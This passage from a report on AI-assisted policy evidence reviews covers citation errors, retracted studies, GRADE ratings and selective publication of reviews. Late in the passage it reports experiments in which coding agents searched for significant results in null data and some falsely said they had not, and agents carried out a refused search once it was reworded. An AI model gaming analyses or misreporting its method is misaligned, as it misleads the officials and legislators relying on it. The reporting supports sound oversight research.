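| Treatment | Therapy is as good as or better than psychiatric drugs | Antidepressants compared with each other and with a placebo, but no therapy |
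| People | Screen time affects children's sleep | College students |
| Place | Doctors overprescribe asthma drugs to American children | One programme in Texas |
| Dates | Antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose 800% from 1993 to 2009 | An eight-fold increase from 1995 to 2005 |
| Outcome | School recess has declined since the 1970s | How 8- and 9-year-olds behaved in class, with and without daily recess |
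| Argument | Software for welfare compliance should follow modular design principles | An article arguing against excessive conditions on welfare |

The last row comes from Deloitte's report. The article exists, but its title differs from the one in the footnote, and the description of its argument comes from the journalist.

Such errors are older than AI, and nothing in the American case shows which of them came from a model and which from a person. A likely cause is that people write a claim first and then look for a reference. They tend to take the closest match and may never ask whether the claim is true. Officials seem to have corrected the MAHA report this way, since they kept most of the claims and changed the sources. A reviewer who follows a protocol collects the studies before writing any conclusions.

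AI makes it much easier to write a claim first and find a source for it afterwards, because a search tool can supply a real paper on almost any subject within seconds. The paper will have a working link and a relevant title, so it will pass an automatic check that it exists, even if it doesn't support the claim. Reviewers can make this fault easier to find by giving the page number and exact sentence they relied on for each important claim. The checker then has to read only one paragraph of the paper, and a reviewer who cannot find such a sentence will notice the problem before the checker does.

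### Studies that exist but should not be trusted

A study can be real, correctly cited and accurately described, and still be worthless as evidence because its data are false. Some of these studies come from paper mills, which sell ready-made research papers to academics who need publications. Others come from researchers who alter or invent their own results. Journals retract such papers when they discover the problem, which can take years.

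Researchers at the University of Cambridge, summarising their 2025 *Nature* article, warn of a growing body of "poisoned literature" and describe a nearly exponential rise in retractions. They also report that systematic reviews unknowingly cite retracted papers, and that most of these reviews remain uncorrected a year after notification. Part of the rise in retractions may reflect better detection, but slow correction is a problem either way. An official who saves time by relying on an existing review, a standard shortcut in rapid evidence reviews, also relies on any retracted studies it includes.

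A single false study can badly distort a meta-analysis, because larger studies get more weight. Cochrane's review of prison visits found an odds ratio of 1.68, which means the visits increased offending. Suppose a paper mill had produced a trial of 1,000 teenagers, in which 20% of the visitors and 30% of the others went on to offend. With the simplest pooling method, which weights results by their statistical precision, the invented trial would receive about two-thirds of the weight. The combined odds ratio would be 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.04. A review that had found clear harm would now suggest a possible benefit. Methods that allow for real differences between trials would give the false one less weight, but it would still pull the result in the same direction.

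The Cambridge researchers expect language models to make this worse by producing convincing manuscripts and doctored data in large numbers. This is a forecast, and their page gives no count of such papers. One of their examples is less worrying because it reported real results, from experiments that an AI system had designed and run. The system was the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and its paper passed peer review for a workshop at a machine learning conference in March 2025. A reviewer who excluded every paper written with AI would lose sound research and still let in data falsified by people. Whether the data are genuine and others can inspect them matters more than whether AI wrote the paper.

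The same researchers propose a network of databases that would continuously add new studies, remove compromised ones and recalculate the results. *A fully AI-generated paper just passed peer review* (Madhavapeddy, 2025) describes a Cambridge workshop where researchers set out similar principles. Users should be able to see why the system included or excluded each study, and it should flag retracted papers. This would remove most of the delay in correcting results after a retraction, but it would not help with a false study that nobody has yet exposed.

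For now, a commissioner can ask the reviewers to look up every included study in the public Retraction Watch database on the day they submit the review, and again before a bill that relies on it reaches a vote. To guard against false studies that journals have not retracted, the reviewers can repeat the main calculation, leaving out a different study each time. In the prison example, the apparent benefit would turn back into harm when they left out the invented trial. That would not prove the trial false, but they would know to ask its authors for the original data.

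## Rating how strong and how relevant the evidence is

A review that cites only real studies and describes them accurately can still mislead a legislator if the studies are weaker than the summary suggests or concern people unlike those the law would cover. Reviewers therefore rate the certainty of evidence, usually with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to *Striving for High‐Quality Clinical Guidelines*. GRADE comes from medicine, but reviewers can apply its steps to any policy whose effects researchers can measure.

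### How reviewers rate certainty with GRADE

Reviewers rate each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, describe a simplified version in which randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one level for each serious concern and by two for a very serious one. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests* lists five kinds of concern:

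- Risk of bias: the way researchers ran the studies may have distorted the results.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree.
- Indirectness: the people, programme, comparison or outcome differ from those that the decision concerns.
- Imprecision: the confidence interval is too wide to settle the question.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results may be missing. Guyatt and colleagues become suspicious when the evidence consists of small studies funded by industry.

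Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised studies if the effect is large, if people who received more of the programme benefited more, or if the remaining flaws would probably have made the effect look smaller than it is.

The starting level is only a default. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Like the 1979 documentary about prison visits, the study had no comparison group. But hardly anyone suffers a perforated bowel in a given month without a colonoscopy, so the study's rate of 0.85 per 1,000 is strong evidence that the procedure causes this harm. The documentary is weaker evidence that prison visits work, because many teenagers stay out of trouble for three months anyway.

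The rating affects how reviewers word a result and how firmly an expert panel can recommend the policy. The table's meanings follow *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, its wording follows *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization*, and its last column follows Guyatt (2025), *Core GRADE 7*.

| Certainty | Meaning | Wording for an important benefit | Usual recommendation |
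|---|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "reduces" | Strong or conditional |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may differ substantially | "probably reduces" | Strong or conditional |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially | "may reduce" | Conditional |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially | "uncertain whether it reduces" | Conditional |

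### A favourable result that ends as low certainty

Suppose a minister wants a law that gives every teenager a mentor after a first arrest. Reviewers find four randomised trials with 1,000 teenagers in total. Of the 500 without a mentor, 150 (30%) reoffended, compared with 120 (24%) of the 500 with one. If the reviewers treat the four trials as one, the risk ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.98. Mentoring appears to cut reoffending by a fifth, and the result is statistically significant. The reviewers then rate this evidence.

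1. All four studies are randomised trials, so the rating starts at high.
2. In three of the trials, with 850 of the teenagers, the researchers lost track of many participants. Those who were offending may have been the hardest to trace. Because these trials dominate the result, the reviewers lower the rating to moderate for risk of bias.
3. All four trials point the same way, so inconsistency does not change the rating.
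4. The confidence interval excludes 1, so the reviewers do not lower the rating for imprecision if the minister only wants to know whether mentoring helps at all. If the finance ministry had insisted on at least three fewer reoffenders per 100, they would lower it, because the interval runs from about ten fewer to less than one fewer.
5. The trials counted arrests within six months, but the bill is meant to reduce adult crime. The reviewers lower the rating to low for indirectness.
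6. The reviewers find no sign of missing trials, so the rating stays at low.

The review should therefore say that mentoring may reduce reoffending. The best estimate is still a reduction of a fifth, and the low rating means that a better trial could easily give a different answer, not that mentoring fails. The minister could reasonably fund a pilot with a comparison group and a long follow-up, but requiring every local authority to provide mentors would be harder to justify.

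Two careful teams may rate the same trials differently, because no rule fixes how many flaws make a trial high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues mention one review that required a single flaw, another that required two out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They think one or two is reasonable and more is questionable. With a threshold of three, the mentoring trials might have passed, and the evidence would then have been rated moderate, high enough for a strong recommendation. The reviewers should therefore set the threshold in the protocol, before they know how it will affect the rating.

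When making recommendations, panels consider people's values, costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity as well as the certainty of the evidence, so a cheap and harmless programme may be worth trying on low-certainty evidence. A statutory evidence standard that requires a particular kind of study can leave less room for such judgement.

### What a fluent summary hides

Rapid evidence reviews often leave out a formal rating, so readers have to judge the strength of the evidence from the wording. Suppose an AI-assisted synthesis says that "research shows mentoring cuts reoffending by 20% to 25% and could save £300 million". The 20% comes from four trials, the 25% from an observational study of one city, and the £300 million from a think tank's report. A checker would find that all the sources exist and contain these figures. But a reader couldn't tell from the sentence that the first figure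 has low certainty, the second has even lower certainty, and the third is a projection.

A hurried official could write the same sentence, but one who had read the documents could explain the difference if a legislator asked. An official who had read only the AI's summary might not know there was a difference.

Asking a language model how strong the evidence is may not help. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 openly available models to grade the evidence behind short medical claims on a four-level scale, and their grades were no better than chance. The models were fairly small and saw only the claim, not the studies, and few experts could grade evidence from a single sentence either. So the result is mainly a warning against pasting a claim into a chatbot and asking how well supported it is.

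Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave stronger models hypotheses in biology, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene, each with up to 16 results from related experiments as evidence. The models had to estimate the probability that each hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

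The models tended to put the probabilities too low, but in SciConBench, agents often overstated how certain the evidence was. An official therefore cannot correct for the problem by always trusting a model a little less. On the questions about drugs, the models also gave too much weight to broad summaries only indirectly related to the hypothesis. The order of the results also affected their answers, so a team could shuffle the studies and rerun the synthesis to see whether the conclusion changes.

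Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model on such questions, and its probabilities became much more accurate, which suggests that developers can fix part of the problem. But when the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it largely lost its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Training on medical evidence therefore might not make a model good at judging evidence on crime or schools.

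Models also have trouble appraising individual studies, which takes a person an estimated 30 to 60 minutes per study. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), models checked rheumatology papers against STROBE, a checklist of what observational studies should report. They agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting, but less on complex questions about methods. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models and people agreed on only 61% of overall judgements about risk of bias. Some of that disagreement is probably due to inconsistency among the people, since Guyatt and colleagues note that human reviewers often disagree with each other when they use Cochrane's own tool.

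### What the builders of Policy Atlas learned

Nesta's team had to solve this problem for officials who wanted to know what kind of evidence they were looking at. The early version of Policy Atlas gave evidence star ratings, which the team later dropped, and also rated each policy's likely impact from one to five. Nesta defined an impact score of five as strong causal evidence, so a policy with a tiny but well-proven effect could have scored five. A minister would probably read that score as a large effect.

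To test how well the current version sorts documents into categories, the team labelled 90 documents by hand and compared several models. According to Policy Atlas, the best model, GPT-5.2, put 76.7% in the right category, so it got 21 of the 90 wrong. The tool discards classifications below a set level of confidence and shows users the model's reason for each one, so an official can spot some of the mistakes.

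The team also found that the tool's first extraction method caused problems with systematic reviews, because it looked for a single study's sample size and effect, while reviews combine many studies. The tool now has a separate method for reviews.

Policy Atlas then groups documents about similar policies into themes. Each theme takes the highest qualifying score among its documents, and the tool caps that score if, for example, the sample is small or there is only one study. This is quicker than GRADE, but it leaves out several of GRADE's checks.

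| Consideration | GRADE | Policy Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | Trials start high, non-randomised studies low | Systematic reviews score highest and expert opinion lowest, with randomised and quasi-experimental studies level |
| How well researchers ran the study | A reason to lower the rating | The tool classifies from the title and abstract |
| Small numbers | A reason to lower the rating | A penalty for causal studies and a cap for themes |
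| Disagreement between studies | A reason to lower the rating | Not among the caps that the team describes |
| Fit with the decision | A reason to lower the rating | Nesta plans to add transferability |

Taking the highest score also means one wrongly classified document could raise the score of a whole theme. Even a correct score could mislead readers. A theme on prison visits could score near the top because the Campbell review of them is a systematic review. That score would mean the evidence about visits is strong, but a minister who saw five stars might conclude that visits work.

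The team acknowledges that no single hierarchy suits every policy area. An official planning social care may learn more from interviews with people who use the service than from a trial, and a small sample is less of a weakness in an interview study. Policy Atlas therefore keeps low-scoring documents visible. This is a sensible compromise for a tool that helps officials decide what to read, but its score can't replace a certainty rating in an impact assessment.

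### How models handle mixed sources

Most tests of AI reviews use medical studies, but policy teams also read reports from consultancies, ministries and newspapers. In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026) collected 1,893 documents on AI and work and selected 244 to test models on: 103 research papers, 30 industry reports, 30 policy briefs and 81 news articles, blogs and similar pieces. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM screened the documents, extracted details, analysed each source and wrote a synthesis. Two experts judged the results without knowing which system had produced which output.

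No system was best at every task. Claude Sonnet 4 made the most accurate screening decisions (82.8%), while GPT-5 found the most relevant documents (91.8%) but also included more irrelevant ones. All four systems extracted titles and publishers correctly more than 90% of the time, but were much less accurate with authors and references. In the analysis, summaries of methods and key findings scored about 4 out of 5. The systems did worse at identifying a source's limitations, which reviewers most need to know to rate certainty.

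Performance also declined when the systems had to judge credibility or compare sources. An example from the same field shows why this matters. In 2024 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that generative AI might take over up to 30% of the hours people work by 2030. A 2025 study of about 25,000 Danish workers found no significant change in their hours or wages within the first year after chatbots arrived. The first is a scenario for 2030 and the second measures the recent past, so a summary that reports "mixed evidence" would wrongly suggest that they disagree.

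Shafqat and colleagues propose giving each task to the system that does it best, with experts checking every stage. They have not yet compared this approach with a single system or a team of people working without AI, and they did not measure how long it takes. All their documents were in English, and the models date from 2025. Their evidence for the weak points is therefore stronger than their evidence for their proposed remedy.

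### Whether an effect found elsewhere will hold here

A study can be strong evidence about its participants but weak evidence about anyone else. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody treatments for covid-19. Sound trials from 2020 and 2021 showed that the antibodies reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The protein the antibodies attach to then changed in the omicron variant, and laboratory tests showed that the treatments had become much less effective. Without any new trials, the WHO panel concluded that the old ones were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the treatments.

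In medicine, differences between the people studied and the people a policy would affect are rarely a reason to lower the rating. Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers not to lower it just because trial patients were older or from a different ethnic group, since the relative effect of a treatment seldom differs between such groups. Social programmes give more cause for concern because, unlike a pill, a programme such as mentoring varies from place to place, depending on who the mentors are and how long they stay. Guyatt and colleagues also warn that researchers often describe such programmes too vaguely for anyone to reproduce them.

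The result also depends on what the comparison group received. If the trials took place in cities without youth services, mentoring may add much less in a city where every arrested teenager already sees a youth worker.

The same relative effect can produce very different benefits. In the mentoring example, a risk ratio of 0.80 means that mentoring prevents six in every 100 teenagers from reoffending in a district where 30 would otherwise do so, but only two in a district where ten would. At £1,000 per mentor, preventing one teenager from reoffending costs about £17,000 in the first district and £50,000 in the second. A summary that reports only a 20% reduction leaves out this difference, so an official should ask for the local reoffending rate before deciding what the programme is worth.

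A model can list where each trial took place and what its comparison group received, if the papers report it, but it can't find out from those papers how many mentors a particular council could recruit. Somebody has to work out which conditions made the programme succeed in the trials and then check whether they exist locally.

### What a text-based tool leaves out

Policy Atlas searches two indexes, and neither contains everything that bears on a decision. Probation officers may know that teenagers miss appointments when the bus service stops at six, but nobody has written it up. A department's own records may show that an earlier mentoring scheme collapsed. Avis and colleagues point out that the chatbot in the Foreign Office pilot used only public information.

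GRADE reviewers count practical experience as evidence, although of very low certainty. Guyatt and colleagues criticise panels that declare there is "no evidence" when they could draw on clinical experience or studies of similar patients. An official whose search returns no results could make the same mistake.

Research in poorly indexed languages may also be missing. Margaret Foster, who runs evidence synthesis services at Texas A&M University's medical library, says in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* that AI creates a "false sense that everything has been searched". Tools often lack access to paid databases, and users may not notice because the answer still looks complete.

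These gaps could gradually change which sources governments rely on. Of the 1,893 documents that Shafqat and colleagues collected, 80% were news, media or blog pieces and 17% were research papers. A tool that treated every document alike would mostly summarise journalism. The systems also produced their best analyses from industry reports, perhaps because companies write them to be easy to summarise. Organisations that want to influence policy would have good reason to publish many clear, searchable reports, while a council that keeps its findings in a spreadsheet would have little influence. None of these studies measured whether officials' sources have changed, so this is a prediction.

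### The case that AI widens the evidence

People who review evidence by hand leave things out too. Rapid reviews take shortcuts, and many officials never commission a review at all. Nesta argues that policy deadlines leave international examples unexamined and that officials dismiss options before anyone has checked the evidence. Policy Atlas searches an academic index of more than 400 million works, which is a much wider search than an afternoon on Google.

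AI can also make foreign-language research usable. Foster, despite her warning, hopes it will give her students access to Chinese research on acupuncture for nausea. *Better results for less money*, from the British anti-poverty charity JRF, reports expert estimates that AI could speed up the stages of synthesis by 30% to 90%. Tools could then keep reviews up to date by adding new studies as they appear.

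After Kennedy, the US health secretary, said that science did not support the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, the New Republic's writer tried asking Elicit. Its answer was that studies had consistently found no link, even when the writer rephrased the question. That answer would have served a policymaker well. But researchers have studied this question many times, so the tool only had to find a settled conclusion, which is much easier than weighing a few weak studies.

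AI is therefore most useful for published research and does little for knowledge that nobody has written down. Teams could use some of the time they save to collect that knowledge. The researcher who used AI in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial finished 27 hours sooner, which would be enough time to interview a dozen probation officers.

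## Choosing among many reviews: selective use when reviews are cheap

A review can cite real studies, rate them fairly and still mislead a legislator if the commissioner asked for several reviews and published only one. When a review took months, a commissioner who disliked the answer could not easily get another, but with a tool that takes an hour, they can run ten reviews in two days and publish the one they prefer.

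Choosing the most favourable of several reviews is selective use of evidence, as is choosing favourable findings within one review, but it is harder to notice because the published review may contain no error or omission. It can also happen without bad faith. An official may think the first draft misses the point, change the prompt, run the review again and stop when the answer looks right. If only favourable answers look right to the official, this becomes an unintentional search for a favourable review.

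### The best of ten reviews

As an illustration, suppose ministers propose 100 policies, of which 50 work and 50 do not. A review is favourable 80% of the time if the policy works and 20% of the time if it does not.

If each policy gets one review, the review is favourable for 40 of the policies that work and 10 of those that do not. A legislator who reads a favourable review can therefore be 80% confident that the policy works (40 ÷ 50), up from 50% before reading it.

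Now suppose each commissioner runs ten independent reviews and publishes the most favourable. An ineffective policy has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting ten unfavourable reviews, so about 45 of the 50 ineffective policies get at least one favourable review, as do virtually all of the 50 that work. A published favourable review now justifies only 53% confidence that the policy works (50 ÷ 95), compared with 50% without any review. But a legislator who does not know about the other nine reviews will still be 80% confident.

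| Reviews run before the commissioner publishes the best | Ineffective policies that get a favourable review | Confidence that a favourable review justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

Much of the damage comes early. Three attempts, which is an ordinary amount of redrafting, already reduce 80% to 67%.

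Publishing all ten reviews restores the information lost through selective use. Each favourable review multiplies the odds that the policy works by four, and each unfavourable one divides them by four. An ineffective policy would typically get two favourable reviews and eight unfavourable ones, which puts the odds at 1 to 4,096. Ten published reviews are much better evidence than one, so running a review repeatedly is good practice as long as nobody hides the results.

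Publishing even some unfavourable reviews makes a favourable one more informative. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves that if researchers can try one analysis after another without limit until one succeeds, and never publish a failure, a success leaves a reader's belief unchanged. The theorem also covers cases where some failures become public. If each unfavourable review in the ten-review example had a 50% chance of becoming public and ending the search, a favourable review would justify 73% confidence instead of 53%.

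### Ten runs of the same model

Real runs are not independent, because they use the same model and draw on the same studies. A model that misreads the nine prison-visit trials once will probably misread them again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting several papers on the same dataset as independent evidence, and ten reviews of the same trials are an extreme case.

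One simple way to allow for it is to assume that on some questions every run gives the same answer, which is still right 80% of the time, while on the rest each run's answer is independent of the others.

| Questions on which every run gives the same answer | How often two runs disagree | Confidence after the best of ten | Confidence after publishing ten, all favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 53% | Over 99.9% |
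| 25% | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| 50% | 16% | 62% | 82% |
| All | 0% | 80% | 80% |

The more the runs depend on each other, the harder it is for an official to find a different answer, so selection does less harm. But agreement between the runs is also weaker evidence. If every run gives the same answer on half of all questions, ten unanimous reviews justify 82% confidence, hardly more than a single review does. A minister who announced that "ten separate AI reviews" supported a bill would be greatly overstating the evidence.

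Recent experiments give a rough idea of how often runs disagree. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), researchers repeatedly gave AI agents the same simulated financial data. Two runs of the same agent reached different conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the agent. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the abstracts of relevant trials and asked them about medical treatments. When the researchers asked the same question twice, the two answers pointed in different directions about 24% of the time.

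If those rates applied to policy reviews, the best of ten would justify between 57% and 66% confidence. Neither experiment tested complete reviews, and Yun and colleagues counted two answers as disagreeing if only one was "uncertain". The range is still well below 80%, so the problem remains even when the reviews share a model.

Complete reports may vary more, because each run also does its own search. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research the same question about cybersecurity ten times. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, but two reports usually shared only one or two. They shared about one in eight of the organisations, products and other named things. By the tenth report, the tool was still finding new named things at nearly the same rate.

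This result comes from one tool and one broad question, and different web pages can support the same conclusion. But when overlap is low, an official who wants a particular source or example has a good chance of getting it by asking again. The official can also deliberately make the reviews less dependent on one another by switching to another company's model or changing the inclusion rules.

### Whether the answer follows the prompt

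An official can also ask a loaded question. Yun and colleagues compared answers to pairs such as "How effective is this treatment?" and "How ineffective is this treatment?", supplying the same trial abstracts for both. The answers agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they asked the positive version twice. Repeating the question thus changed the conclusion in about 24 cases per hundred, and the loaded wording added only about four more. The gap grew to almost eight points in longer conversations where the user kept pressing the same view.

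This is good news for officials who worry that a clumsy question might bias a summary. But officials who want a certain answer can still ask as often as they like, using wording that would not look bad if it became public.

Stronger instructions have larger effects, though not always the expected ones. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked a model 480 times to explain fixed tables of results. In one prompt, they told it to build the strongest possible case that the findings mattered. In another, they told it to be "as brutally critical as possible". They then used a second model to assess whether each report got the facts wrong and whether its tone was more positive or negative than the results justified.

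| What the results showed | Supportive prompt: facts wrong | Supportive prompt: tone skewed | Hostile prompt: facts wrong | Hostile prompt: tone skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 3% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 13% | 0% | 83% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 90% | 7% | 100% |
| A study too small to settle the question | 100% | 97% | 70% | 100% |

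With a neutral prompt, the model got the facts wrong at most 3% of the time. The supportive prompt did not make it invent benefits. The 100% in the last row mostly reflects reports in which the model described a small study's inconclusive result as a credible finding of no effect. The hostile prompt was more damaging because it led the model to cast doubt on a real effect nearly every time. On this evidence, a minister could more easily get a damning summary to justify scrapping a programme that works than a false claim of success to justify keeping a useless one.

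Tone still matters in policy documents, because a legislator who reads "reduces" instead of "may reduce" will think the evidence is stronger than it is. But Balani and Panda do not cover searching, because their model received the results and could not leave any out.

AI search tools can leave out one side of a debate entirely. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked several of these tools 168 leading questions on controversial subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided if it contained no statement supporting one of the two sides. In the tools' "deep research" modes, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot.

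The measure does not record which side an answer took, so some of these answers may have rejected the premise of the question. But the researchers also show GPT-5 giving one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. The tools date from August 2025, and newer ones may do better. An official can guard against one-sided answers by listing the main disagreements in a field before the model writes anything, then checking that the draft covers each one, as *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) suggests.

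The same guide recommends telling the model to write from a chosen stance, because models tend to sound neutral by default. This is reasonable for an academic essay whose author declares the stance. But a legislator reading a review prepared for a minister would need to see the prompt to know that the review was written from a chosen stance.

### Selection inside a single run

AI agents that analyse data can try many methods before reporting one, so an official who runs an agent only once may still receive the best of many attempts. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four advanced agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. A valid test would give a statistically significant result about 5% of the time, but the agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time.

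Some agents searched for favourable results and claimed they had not, so an agent's own account of its method is not enough to show that it ran a fair test. The wording of the request also matters, because the word "compelling" invites a search for such results. Balani and Panda describe an experiment in which two agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them misconduct, but carried out much the same search when the prompt presented it as reporting uncertainty.

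AI agents can also lean towards a view when nobody asks them for a particular result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. In an earlier study, 42 teams of human researchers had analysed the same data, and their estimates tended to match their views on immigration. Miao and colleagues gave some agents a short statement of belief on one side of the question and gave others one on the opposite side, then told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between the human teams.

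Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses. The two groups got nearly the same results in the first round, then diverged because each tried more of the methods that favoured its side. At the end, each agent also tended to report one of its more favourable results. One agent that favoured immigration attributed a negative result to differences between countries and looked for a way to remove them, while an agent on the other side accepted almost the same result.

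Reviewers could not easily spot this. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports in the full experiment, which also covered coffee, social media and gut bacteria. Human experts checked a sample of 40 reports, and a majority of them found no major error in 31. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so ten would cost less than $17.

A literature review involves different choices, such as search terms, date limits and outcomes, but they allow the same kind of drift.

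### How politicians and officials respond to evidence

Selecting a favourable review is useful only if it influences someone. Most research on this is experimental, and in some experiments politicians do respond to findings. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs when they saw them. The mayors gave more weight to larger studies but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

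In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues told mayors about research on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a simple way to collect more tax. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Columbia Business School describes the session as one presentation and a printed brief, and reports a 33% increase in adoption, measured 15 to 24 months later. Together, the two figures imply a rise from about 30% to 40%.

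That is a large effect for one talk and a leaflet, and it should encourage anyone who produces honest reviews. It also suggests that a brief that cites evidence selectively could work just as well. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a comment on the study, warns that mayors face too much information and many motivated people offering them selective evidence.

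Politicians respond less well to evidence when they already hold a view. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments with 954 Danish politicians, who compared two suppliers of a public service using performance figures that allowed only one correct answer. Many misread the figures when that answer went against their attitudes. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and largely the same results among ordinary voters.

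More evidence strengthened the bias, according to the textbook site PoliSciData, though the researchers had expected the opposite. *Biased by Design?* describes later research in which politicians resisted attempts to reduce the bias more than the public did. Publishing all ten reviews may therefore not settle an argument, because partisan readers on either side may find something in them to support their view. An official could give such readers a summary of how many reviews pointed each way, but the experiments did not test whether that works.

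Officials have similar habits. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's former Department for International Development. The staff showed confirmation bias, judging evidence more favourably when it matched their ideology, although both organisations had an explicit mission to be impartial. In a further experiment, discussion among colleagues seemed to reduce some of the biases, but an official who works alone with a chatbot does not have that discussion.

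*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) compared policymakers with researchers and other development staff. The policymakers began more optimistic and more certain about programmes, although they knew less about them. Participants adjusted their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and paid little attention to how wide the confidence intervals were.

This weakens the remedy of full publication. In the illustration, one favourable review and one unfavourable review cancel out and leave a reader 50% confident. A reader who gives the unfavourable one only half its proper weight ends up 67% confident. (The half is an assumption; the experiment did not produce that figure.)

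Two further experiments suggest what kind of review an official would choose in order to persuade. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in the United States preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between programmes meant to raise school enrolment. They accepted an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from the same country. Both differences are larger than the effect of most programmes. Policymakers could therefore favour a weak local study over a strong foreign trial, and an official trying to persuade them will find some local studies by limiting the search to them.

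### Selective use before AI

Defenders of cheap reviews can point out that officials and politicians used evidence selectively long before language models existed. The Dutch official who described showing only the findings that supported a conclusion did not need AI, and neither did the departments that pressed outside researchers over their drafts.

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) linked US policy documents to the research they cite. Ruiz-Branch reports in *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science* that Democrats cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans in congressional committees, and that left-leaning think tanks cited it about five times as often as right-leaning ones. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science* describes a follow-up that covered about 425,000 citations of nearly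 200,000 papers, most of them from before today's chatbots. Only 6.7% of the papers were cited by both parties.

The 6.7% overlap is low partly because the average paper received only about two citations, and a paper cited once cannot be cited by both parties. The parties also hold hearings on different subjects, so the figure is weaker evidence of cherry-picking than it looks. The difference in how often they cite science is harder to explain this way, though it could reflect a difference in how much each party values research.

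The argument from history is partly right, since partisans with access to a large literature could already find papers to suit them. With AI, they can now get a finished synthesis to suit them. Readers have reasons to trust a synthesis more than a single paper, because it should cover all the relevant studies. A review that someone chose from ten because it suited them has lost that advantage, even if each of the ten followed its protocol.

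### What cheap reviews do for scrutiny

Opponents, journalists and parliamentary committees can use the same tools. Until recently, a legislator who doubted a ministry's review needed months and a budget to commission another. A committee can now run its own review of the same question within a day.

There is already evidence that AI re-analysis can expose fragile claims. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI to repeat published analyses with different choices of method. Across 306 claims that one thing raises or lowers another, on average only 24% of the alternative analyses supported the published claim, and 23% did when only the choices rated as valid were kept. An analysis that fails to support a claim doesn't necessarily contradict it, since a result that narrowly misses significance also counts as a failure. Few referees could have done this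 much checking by hand. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes agents doing the simpler task of repeating published results from the original data.

Agents also make a hidden search through analyses easier to reconstruct, because software can log every analysis it tries, while people rarely write down all the ones they dropped. Miao and colleagues used such logs to collect 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration data, for about $100, and compared each human team's result with them. Of the human results that were statistically significant, 40% were in the most extreme 5% of the range. Gunsilius and colleagues reran each agent on parts of the data to measure how much more often it chose an analysis when the result looked good. Correcting for this brought the false positive rate in their simulations down to close to 5%.

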